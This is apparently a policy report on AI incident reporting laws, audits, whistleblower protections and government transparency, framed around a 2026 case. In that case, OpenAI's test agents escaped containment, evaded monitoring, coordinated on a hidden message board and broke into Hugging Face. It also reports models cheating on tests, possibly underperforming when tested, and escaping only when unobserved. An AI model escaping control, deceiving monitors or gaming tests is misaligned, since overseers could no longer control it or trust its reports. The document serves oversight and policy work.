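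The hardest part to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk". The breach did limited financial damage, and Arnold and Llerena consider it far from the mass harm the law describes. They add that most capability improvements make the possible consequences of a model's actions more serious, so a broad reading of the phrase could make nearly every new model reportable.

A regulator that wanted the report could still probably have defended asking for it. The legal definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. The incident fell short of the definition only in scale, and it has to demonstrate a greater risk of a catastrophe, not cause one. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" about loss of control.

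California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the event "did not meet the threshold". He said this 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their findings. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

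Under either reading, the category requires a developer to settle the difficult questions before it reports anything. Establishing what the agents had hidden took weeks of investigation. A company could let the deadline pass while honestly unsure whether its model had deceived it, and the state would never receive the information it needed to form its own view.

### Deadlines and contents

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, though New York's law is not yet in force.

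If these deadlines had applied to the July breach, counting from July 20, OpenAI would have had until July 23 under the 72-hour rule and until August 4 under California's. It published on July 21, so the breach doesn't show that the deadlines are too slow, although a less forthcoming company might have used all the time it had.

The case shows that "discovering" an incident needs a definition. An OpenAI team saw some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who might have recognised its importance learned of it much later. If the reporting deadline runs only from when senior staff understand an incident, a company with poor internal communication gets more time than a well-run one. It would be better to count from when any employee responsible for safety or security has good reason to suspect an incident.

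California asks for very little in the report itself. Counsel Stack, a legal research service, reproduces the section of the law, which lists four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- "a short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

A developer could report all this in a few short sentences, as in this invented example: "On July 11, models under internal test entered another company's servers. They evaded our monitoring in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. Internal use: yes." Nobody could tell from this how the models got out or whether they might do it again. If the developer learns more later, it "may" amend the report but doesn't have to. A first account that leaves out two months of earlier signs, as OpenAI's did, could therefore be the only one the state ever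 receives.

The public can't read the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. The summary covers only reports the office has reviewed, so if developers share Snow's reading of the law, the first one could leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

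### Other American disclosure laws

Companies have other disclosure duties in the United States, but lawmakers designed most of them for different problems. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, Reuters, 2026) describes the main ones. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data, and federal rules add duties in fields such as health care and finance. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about the safety of its products.

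A dangerous event inside a laboratory can fall outside all of these laws. Suppose a developer finds that its new model has been disabling the software that monitors it. Merken and Scarcella's account suggests that the developer may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no personal data has leaked, investors have lost nothing and the company has made no false claims. Data breach laws can also put the heavier burden on the victim. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had to check whether they had reached customers' data and whom it had to notify, while OpenAI may have had no duty to disclose anything.

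### What a full report would answer

Arnold and Llerena list the questions they think officials needed answered after the breach, including several from the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper. The table compares the main questions with what OpenAI had disclosed by the end of August.

| Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| How strong was the containment? | The company had tested the environment, which had no direct internet access. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a connected service. |
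| What had OpenAI told the models to do? | Solve very hard hacking tasks. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. |
| How did the models differ from public versions? | They ran without several of the usual protections. In a later test, ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely. |
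| How long did detection take? | The alert came on July 19, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. |
| Were there earlier signs? | Yes, from late May, and OpenAI accepts that some should have led to an earlier response. |
| Whom did OpenAI warn, and when? | It notified Hugging Face after making the connection on July 20, and the public on July 21. |
| When will testing resume? | Some research was slowly resuming under new controls, while the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. |

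Each answer changes how worried an outsider should be. If the environment had been flimsy, the breach would mostly show carelessness, whereas an escape from a strong one reveals more about the model. Knowing the instructions helps an outsider judge whether the behaviour could appear in ordinary use. OpenAI had given its agents many tasks that may have had no solution and no good way to give up, which put them under unusual pressure. But customers also give agents impossible tasks, usually without knowing it.

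The comparison with public versions is reassuring about ChatGPT, but if ordinary protections make such a difference, the most dangerous place to run a model may be in research at the company that built it. OpenAI also found that its monitoring of models' written reasoning, as it stood in August, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company was not running that monitoring on these tests.

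This account is fuller than any American law would have required, and some of it is embarrassing. But readers still have to trust OpenAI on the points where it had the most to lose. According to Mission Local, the outside investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which left out both the signs in May and the detection in July. They also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response. An official with the power to demand documents could ask who read the warnings in May and what they did next.

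### Incidents at other companies

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar events within days of OpenAI's first post. Merken and Scarcella report that some of Anthropic's Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mission Local reports that the Meta incident also involved access to an outside organisation's systems, and that SB 53 didn't cover it either. The EU's AI Office has since sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

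In early September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to another case, the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not made public. OpenAI had written in July that its review found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. That statement may well be consistent with the German case, but OpenAI itself decided which events were serious enough to describe.

Other developers have made no similar disclosures, but KQED points out that incidents may still have occurred. Outsiders can't tell a company with excellent containment from one that keeps quiet about its incidents. By November the California governor's office was referring to "dozens" of recent cases in which models had escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere.

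### Which events should count?

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on August 21, 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

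This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and because it says "could", no actual harm is needed. But it requires a third party, so the agents' message board and their break-ins to OpenAI's own network in June and July would probably not count by themselves, although they were the warnings that came before the attack. A model that sabotaged its developer's monitoring wouldn't count either. OpenAI separately asked for stronger security rules to stop models from getting round a company's internal controls. Those rules might prevent some of these events, but they wouldn't require companies to tell the state about them.

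Critics suspect a commercial motive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Darren Kimura, a chief executive who argues that OpenAI can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than its competitors. That is a fair concern about constant monitoring, which takes a lot of computing power. It hardly applies to incident reports, because a company only has to write one after an incident, which it needs to investigate anyway.

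A wider approach is to include near misses, or events that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts these as incidents, as safety research in other fields does. In aviation, two aircraft that pass too close together reveal much the same fault in a procedure as two that collide, and near misses are far more common, so investigators can learn from them without waiting for a crash.

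The unauthorised internet access in May was a near miss in this sense. If OpenAI had been required to report it, someone would have had to write a description and get a senior person to approve it, which might have brought the problem to the right people six weeks before the attack. Even if the state agency had not understood why the incident mattered, the company would have had to think about it.

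Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much the government or the public is likely to learn from an event. They suggest three grounds for a report: the event was unexpected, it revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or it exposed a failure of safety or security. Model theft would count even if it had not yet harmed anyone. Deception or loss of control would also be enough to require a report. An agency could then revise the list, dropping kinds of event it already understands well.

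Their approach suits a new technology, but "likely to teach the government something" is too vague for a duty that carries fines. A workable law could start with a few events that a company can recognise on the day:

- a model leaves its test environment or gains access that the developer had blocked;
- a model enters an outsider's system without permission;
- a model disables or deceives the software that monitors it;
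- someone steals or tampers with the weights of a frontier model.

Developers could report lesser problems voluntarily. *Bloomberg Government's Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal that would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, while reports of near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Reports of escapes should also be mandatory. The July breach caused no deaths and shut down no power grid, so reporting it might have been voluntary under this proposal.

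### A short notice, then a full report

A single deadline can't make reports both fast and complete. OpenAI needed 37 days from connecting the attack to its own models to publish a full account. If companies had to report everything within 72 hours, they would submit guesses, and the work would take up the time of the engineers trying to stop the attack. But if they could wait 37 days to report anything, the first notice would come too late to help other possible victims.

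When quick reporting would interfere with handling an incident, Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a simple notice first and a thorough report once the company has resolved the incident or officials ask for it. The notice could be as brief as California's current form. The full report would answer the questions in the table above, and officials would need the power to investigate anything it left out. The law should also set a deadline for the full report, perhaps 45 days with an update if the work isn't finished, because a company could otherwise delay it by continuing to call the incident unresolved.

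Early notices would be even more useful if victims and developers sent them to the same agency. On July 16, Hugging Face knew that an AI had attacked it but didn't know whose it was. OpenAI had evidence of agents misbehaving but hadn't yet connected it to Hugging Face. An agency with notices from both companies might have connected the misbehavior to the attack sooner.

### Bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, before the breach, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The federal bill would give companies seven days after discovering certain dangerous incidents to notify the Commerce Department, which would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. PYMNTS reports that the bill covers attempts to evade human oversight, so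 if it had been law in July, it would probably have applied to the breach without proof of injury.

According to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a model's escape to the federal government within 72 hours. The post argues that this would put useful pressure on developers. Since nobody can make a networked test environment perfectly secure, a company that wanted to file fewer reports would have a reason to build models that don't try to escape.

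Other proposals would give the government more power to act. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a bill that would generally apply to companies with at least $500 million in revenue and AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. In *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, Gold (2026) reports on a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties for certain AI companies.

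None of these is law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Too many reports

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer. Some limit on reporting is reasonable. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. Suppose a developer runs two million test attempts a month and its models try something forbidden in one of every 200. If the law required a report for each of those incidents, that company would file 10,000 a month, and an official reading them all could easily miss a serious one.

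Moran's bill might have this problem, depending on how regulators define an "attempt" to evade oversight. The simplest fix is to require individual reports only when a model succeeds in crossing a boundary. Developers could report the number of failed attempts in their quarterly summaries, where a sudden rise would still be visible.

The objection is much weaker against adding a category for escapes. A state agency could handle even dozens of cases a year across the industry. Arnold and Llerena also observe that a law can cover more events when each report is short, and keep narrow categories for the reports that take substantial work.

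### Punishing candour

A company that discloses an incident can end up worse off than one that hides it. After OpenAI's disclosures, California's attorney general announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. Any developer that had a similar breach and kept quiet has faced neither, and its managers could reasonably conclude that they were right not to disclose it.

Mandatory reporting would correct part of this, because a company that stayed silent would be breaking the law. The penalty has to be large enough to deter silence, and the $1 million maximum under SB 53 is small beside the cost of a scandal. Legislators could also promise that a prompt and truthful report will not by itself lead to a fine, while leaving the company responsible for any damage its model did. The European code of practice offers part of this protection by not treating a report as an admission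 of wrongdoing.

A duty to report incidents favours companies that don't look for them, as does California's rule on summaries of internal risk. The duty therefore needs a minimum standard of monitoring, which is the best argument for that part of OpenAI's proposal. Regulators could also ask every developer what share of its training and testing it monitors, and use that figure to interpret the number of incidents it reports.

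*Congress moves at tech pace* also warns that reports of escapes might fall either because developers have trained models that no longer try to escape, or because the models have learned to try only when nobody is watching. The count would look the same in both cases, but the second would be far more dangerous. An agency shouldn't treat a fall in reports as proof of progress unless the developer can show that its monitoring still catches escapes that testers stage.

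### Has the law changed?

California has passed AI laws since the breach, but none changes what developers must report. Governor Newsom signed one bill on organisations that verify the safety of AI systems and another that creates a register of AI auditors. On November 18, his administration recommended wider incident reporting and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report published the same month with Scott Singer as lead writer, also urges California to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents, which it predicts will become more frequent.

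In the week of December 7 Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1. According to Lost Coast Outpost, it would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The bill would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like the July breach, which the lower threshold alone wouldn't have covered because nobody is known to have been hurt. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, supports amending it.

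The legislature returns in January. Newsom planned an executive order to help state agencies prepare for the new rules before they pass, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). Until a bill passes, California's definition of a critical safety incident remains as it was in July, and a developer whose models did the same thing could again decide for itself whether to tell anyone.

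## How can the answers be checked?

Suppose a developer reports that human experts review 95% of the changes its AI makes to the company's training software. An auditor can check a sample of those changes against the company's records. If the figure is false, a state attorney general can seek a fine. An engineer who knows that most reviews last ten seconds can tell a regulator. Testing a model is the best way to check a claim about what it can do, but it wouldn't help here because this claim is about what people do.

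| Check | What the checker sees | What a result can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Company records, and sometimes staff and systems | The company did what it promised | The company promised too little, or kept poor records |
| Independent evaluation | The model, usually for a limited time | The model can do at least this much | Testers get the wrong version or too little time, or the model holds back |
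| Penalty for false statements | Whatever investigators can obtain once they suspect something | A particular statement was false | The statement was too vague to be false, or the fine is too small to matter |
| Staff who can speak | Daily work, including things nobody wrote down | Officials have something to investigate | Staff fear for their jobs, or the law doesn't protect them |

### The Illinois audit

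In 2025, California dropped a plan for yearly audits, so the first American audit requirement is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Every year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as large, whichever is later. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

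The audit covers one section of the Act. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes that section as the one on frontier AI frameworks, but it also contains the rules on transparency reports, summaries of internal risk, redactions and false statements. The rules on reporting incidents and protecting staff are in other sections, so an auditor has to check whether a company handled an escaped model as its framework promised, but not whether it told the state about the escape.

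The auditor's report has to cover:

- whether the company "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and how to improve compliance;
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- who did the audit, what they examined and how, and any conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper points out that neither office has an explicit right to the full text. The Act exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to get one sometimes. But the officials who decide whether to seek a fine may see less than the auditor the company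 hired.

The first results could also take a while. The Act sets no deadline for auditors to finish, and the Illinois duty to publish a framework starts on the same day as the audit duty, so an audit in early 2028 would have little record of compliance with Illinois law to examine. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that companies run a trial audit first so they can fix problems before they have to publish anything.

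### Following a framework or having a good one

Suppose a company's framework promises to give every new model a 20-question biology test before release. If it does so every time, an auditor should report that the company complied. The auditor doesn't have to ask whether 20 questions are enough to detect a dangerous model. A company that fears a bad audit, or a fine for breaking its own framework, may even promise less.

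The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill introduced in July 2026, would deal with this by adding a second check. The table draws on the bill's text on LegiScan and the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| | Compliance audit | Assessment by a licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company follow its framework? | Do its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
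| Companies covered | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
| Who does the work | An independent third party, with no licence | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who gets the report first | The company | The company and the department at the same time |

In the example, the company would pass the compliance audit but could fail the verifier's review. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says the verifier asks whether the framework would be adequate if the company followed it properly. A company's staff could also ignore an excellent framework, so it makes sense to check both whether the framework is adequate and whether the company follows it.

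The June draft of the Great American AI Act gave both jobs to one licensed verifier, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Splitting the jobs should free more of the scarce safety experts for the harder question. Some work will still overlap, because the verifier must also determine whether the company follows its framework.

Verifiers would work much faster than yearly auditors. After a verifier recommends changes, the company would have 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that is enough. The verifier would also have to report within seven days if a new capability invalidates an earlier favourable finding, and tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

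The weakest part of the plan is the standard that verifiers would apply. LegiScan's text defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes, although few people would call that risk acceptable. Safety experts also have no special skill in predicting a product's benefits, and the company has an incentive to overestimate them. A limit on the risk itself would be easier to apply, though someone would have to decide where to set it.

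OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers in September that the company supports parts of the bill, including independent audits. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### Who pays the auditor?

Under the Illinois law, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but can't make the payment depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent the most blatant kinds of bias, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can choose a different one next year. An auditor with four clients might lose a quarter of its income if one leaves, which gives it a reason not to call a deviation "material".

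The FRONTIER Act would go further for licensed verifiers, requiring them to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but each developer would still choose and pay its own verifier, which would leave some pressure to be lenient. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning verifiers itself, or by requiring companies to get its approval before replacing one.

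The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection is necessary, because no small organisation could pay for a disaster that cost billions of dollars. But a careless verifier would risk little beyond its licence and reputation.

Qualified auditors are scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires. The law firm suggests that cybersecurity auditors could learn the work by 2028. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shared this concern in 2025, calling AI auditing a "nascent industry" and proposing to wait until 2030. The White House's deadline for hiring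 safety auditors is much sooner, at the end of 2026.

To allow for a shortage of verifiers, the FRONTIER Act would give very large developers up to a year to hire one after the Commerce Department licensed the first with capacity to take on the work. That is fair to companies, but if no organisation qualified, the second check would never start. Congress would get a yearly report on the number and independence of verifiers. DLA Piper notes that Virginia has told its officials to study whether licensed verifiers are feasible.

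### What the auditor can see

An audit can prove more when the auditor has more access. Suppose an auditor checks a random sample of 50 changes at the company that reports reviewing 95% of them. If experts reviewed 45 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 82% to 98%, so the company may be right. If the auditor checks 200 changes and experts reviewed 180, the share is still 90%, but the interval narrows to about 86% to 94%, so the company has probably overstated its figure.

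Illinois requires companies to give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. To prevent theft, a company can make auditors read the materials on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are sensible, but they slow the work and could lead auditors to check smaller samples. The FRONTIER Act would also give auditors access to staff and systems. Auditors could then ask engineers how long a review takes, which may not be in the records.

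An auditor also depends on what the company wrote down at the time. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but warns that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. If nobody took minutes when executives discussed a release, an auditor a year later will hear only what they remember and are willing to share. A rule on audits should therefore list the records companies must keep, starting with test logs and the reasons for each release.

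### Testing the model

An independent evaluator has to test a model, preferably the version without safeguards, to find out what it can do, because they can't determine this from records.

Positive results are much stronger evidence than negative ones. If an outside group gets a model to plan a cyberattack from start to finish, the model can do it, whatever its developer has reported. If the group fails, someone with better tools or another month might succeed. SecureBio had only about a week with GPT-5.5, for example. The model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform.

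Evaluators usually need the developer's cooperation, and the developer may limit their time or block their findings. SB 53 lets developers leave such limits out of their transparency reports, and the FRONTIER Act would too.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside risk assessors from reporting certain concerns to the attorney general. The final law's staff protections cover only employees, so an outside evaluator who finds something alarming may have to check a confidentiality agreement before telling an official.

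Repeating a test is the best protection against error and pressure on the testers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. If two teams independently get the same result, readers have less reason to worry about who paid the first team.

### False statements and redactions

The rules on false statements give companies a reason to be accurate even when nobody is auditing them. The table compares two state laws with the federal bill.

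| | California | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it; for large developers, also any about following their frameworks | Same as California | Those in a transparency report, on subjects that the report must cover |
| What is forbidden | Materially false or misleading statements | Same as California | Knowingly inaccurate statements, or knowingly giving a false impression |
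| Who can face a fine | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
| Who can sue for the fine | State attorney general | State attorney general | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |

All three rules make an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects a company whose honest estimate turns out to be wrong. The state rules cover more statements than the FRONTIER Act's. If a chief executive claimed in an interview that a model had passed every safety test when it had failed one, California and Illinois might be able to act. The FRONTIER Act's rule would not apply unless the company repeated the claim in its transparency report. The state rules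 ban false statements by every frontier developer but provide fines only for the large ones.

None of these rules works well on vague statements. Meta's one-sentence claim about Llama 3.1, for example, would be hard to prove false. The rules can also miss narrow statements. Anthropic said publicly that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of its research, although its private estimate was close to double, and even a ban on false impressions probably wouldn't cover that statement. The rules are much more useful when the questions require a number, a range and a method.

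Redactions can hide a false statement as well as a trade secret. In California and Illinois, the company decides what to black out, and no official routinely compares the public version with the original. The FRONTIER Act would require the company to send an unredacted copy to the Commerce Department. If the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a company had removed too much from a verifier's report, the department would have 30 days to review it.

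The bill would also let companies redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which the state laws do not list as a separate reason for redaction. Companies could use this to black out most of what outsiders want to know about safeguards. The bill is unclear about compliance audits, because one clause gives the department a redacted audit report while another seems to require an unredacted copy. Its sponsors should resolve this conflict before the bill passes.

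### What a fine would cost

California's maximum fine of $1 million is small for a company with $500 million in yearly revenue and trivial for one with $30 billion, which takes in $1 million in less than 18 minutes.

| Largest fine | Amount | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $30 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.003% |
| Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.01% |
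| FRONTIER Act, violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | 6% | 0.1% |
| FRONTIER Act, violation lasting a year | $365 million | 73% | 1.2% |

New York has the same maximum fines as Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins. The European maximum of 3% of turnover would be $900 million for the bigger company.

Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million the first time it fails to have an audit done, so a rich developer might find it cheaper to pay than to open its records. Under the federal bill, fines would build up daily, and the same refusal would cost up to $100 million after 100 days. Daily fines matter less for a single false sentence, because a court would have to decide whether the violation continues while the sentence stays online.

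A company that loses such a case would have to explain itself to customers and investors as well as pay a fine. The FRONTIER Act would also let attorneys general ask a court to order compliance, a remedy absent from the fine provisions in the California and Illinois laws. For a company that could easily afford the fine, an order to publish a missing report may matter more. The bill's largest fines, up to $10 million a day, are for developers that disobey an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model.

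### Staff who can speak

Employees see things that never reach an auditor, such as a test that a manager cut short. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) bars a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a concern with reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's disclosure rules.

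The employee can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share reports with directors and officers each quarter. Directors and officers don't receive reports that accuse them.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes most of the people who run dangerous-capability tests. It may not include an engineer who repairs servers and notices that AI agents are sending each other hidden messages. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, including the right to report violations of SB 53, but those rights may not help if the danger they have seen is legal.

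Contractors also lost protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the July 2025 bill as protecting "employees and contractors". That version also applied to activities that "pose a catastrophic risk", without requiring that the danger be specific and substantial. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had sought. "Illusion" goes too far, because the people most likely to understand a danger are still covered. But his complaint about eligibility is fair, since nobody can predict whose job will bring them close to the next incident.

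Illinois protects the same group and also lets them report to its emergency management agency. However, the Illinois Act provides no fines for retaliation and no private right to sue, so an employee fired for reporting would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's frontier law has no whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, he wrote that AI firms weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns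 of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's main complaint, that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable. A compliance audit could easily miss this problem, because a company can complete every step in its framework while rushing all of them. Outsiders should take Robinson's view seriously because he knew how the company produced its reports, but they can't verify it from an essay, and OpenAI's reply is too general to test.

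SB 53's special protection wouldn't have covered the essay even if he had still worked there, because it doesn't cover disclosures to the press or the public. Some limit is reasonable, since an employee who published a model's weaknesses could help attackers. Staff can speak more freely to an official who can demand the company's records, but the public then has to trust that official to act.

Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals have no known connection to Robinson's resignation. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company dismissed someone to protect secrets or to punish a warning. SB 53 gives courts a test for cases where a covered employee has made a protected report. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear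 and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

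## What should governments have to disclose?

An official who receives an incident notice, an auditor's report or an employee's warning might keep it secret. The public then learns nothing from it unless the official acts on it or explains why they didn't.

In June 2026, OpenAI showed the US government its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the model could do. At officials' request, it launched the model on June 26 to only a small group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling users this "bad news". An official report on the model could have told them the reason. But according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the Trump administration told CAISI, the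 government's AI testing unit, to pause public reports of its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order.

Governments that test models and collect companies' reports should have to answer questions too. The table suggests five questions and what officials could reasonably withhold.

| Question to the government | What it should publish | What it can keep confidential |
|---|---|---|
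| Which models did you test? | The name and version of each released model, the dates, and how long testers had | Models that nobody has announced, until their release |
| What did you find? | The abilities tested, and the results in general terms with their margin of error | Test tasks, ways round safeguards, unfixed software flaws |
| Why did you allow, delay or restrict a release? | The legal power used, the kind of danger, and what would end the restriction | Intelligence about particular attackers |
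| What did you do with the reports you received? | How many you received, reviewed, passed on and acted on, and how quickly | Trade secrets, and the identity of staff who gave warnings |
| Could you respond to a serious incident? | Who is in charge, how many qualified staff are available, and the date of the last exercise | Weaknesses that the exercise exposed |

Any of these disclosures could reveal a government's failings. An agency might have to admit that it read only four of the 30 reports it received, or that it had nobody on call at weekends. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the attack on its servers by July 16, five days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. Knowing what officials did in those five days would help the public judge whether they could handle a worse attack.

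### What the June order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

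The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose those partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish a result, a decision or the framework. The choice of agencies also favours secrecy. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, while the Commerce Department, home of CAISI, has only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic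 asset and a new means of attack, which makes it less surprising that security agencies lead.

The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to direct Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Export controls limit the supply of sensitive technology to foreign countries and people. Graylin and Rosenwasser report in Lawfare that officials cited a possible jailbreak of the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone until July 1.

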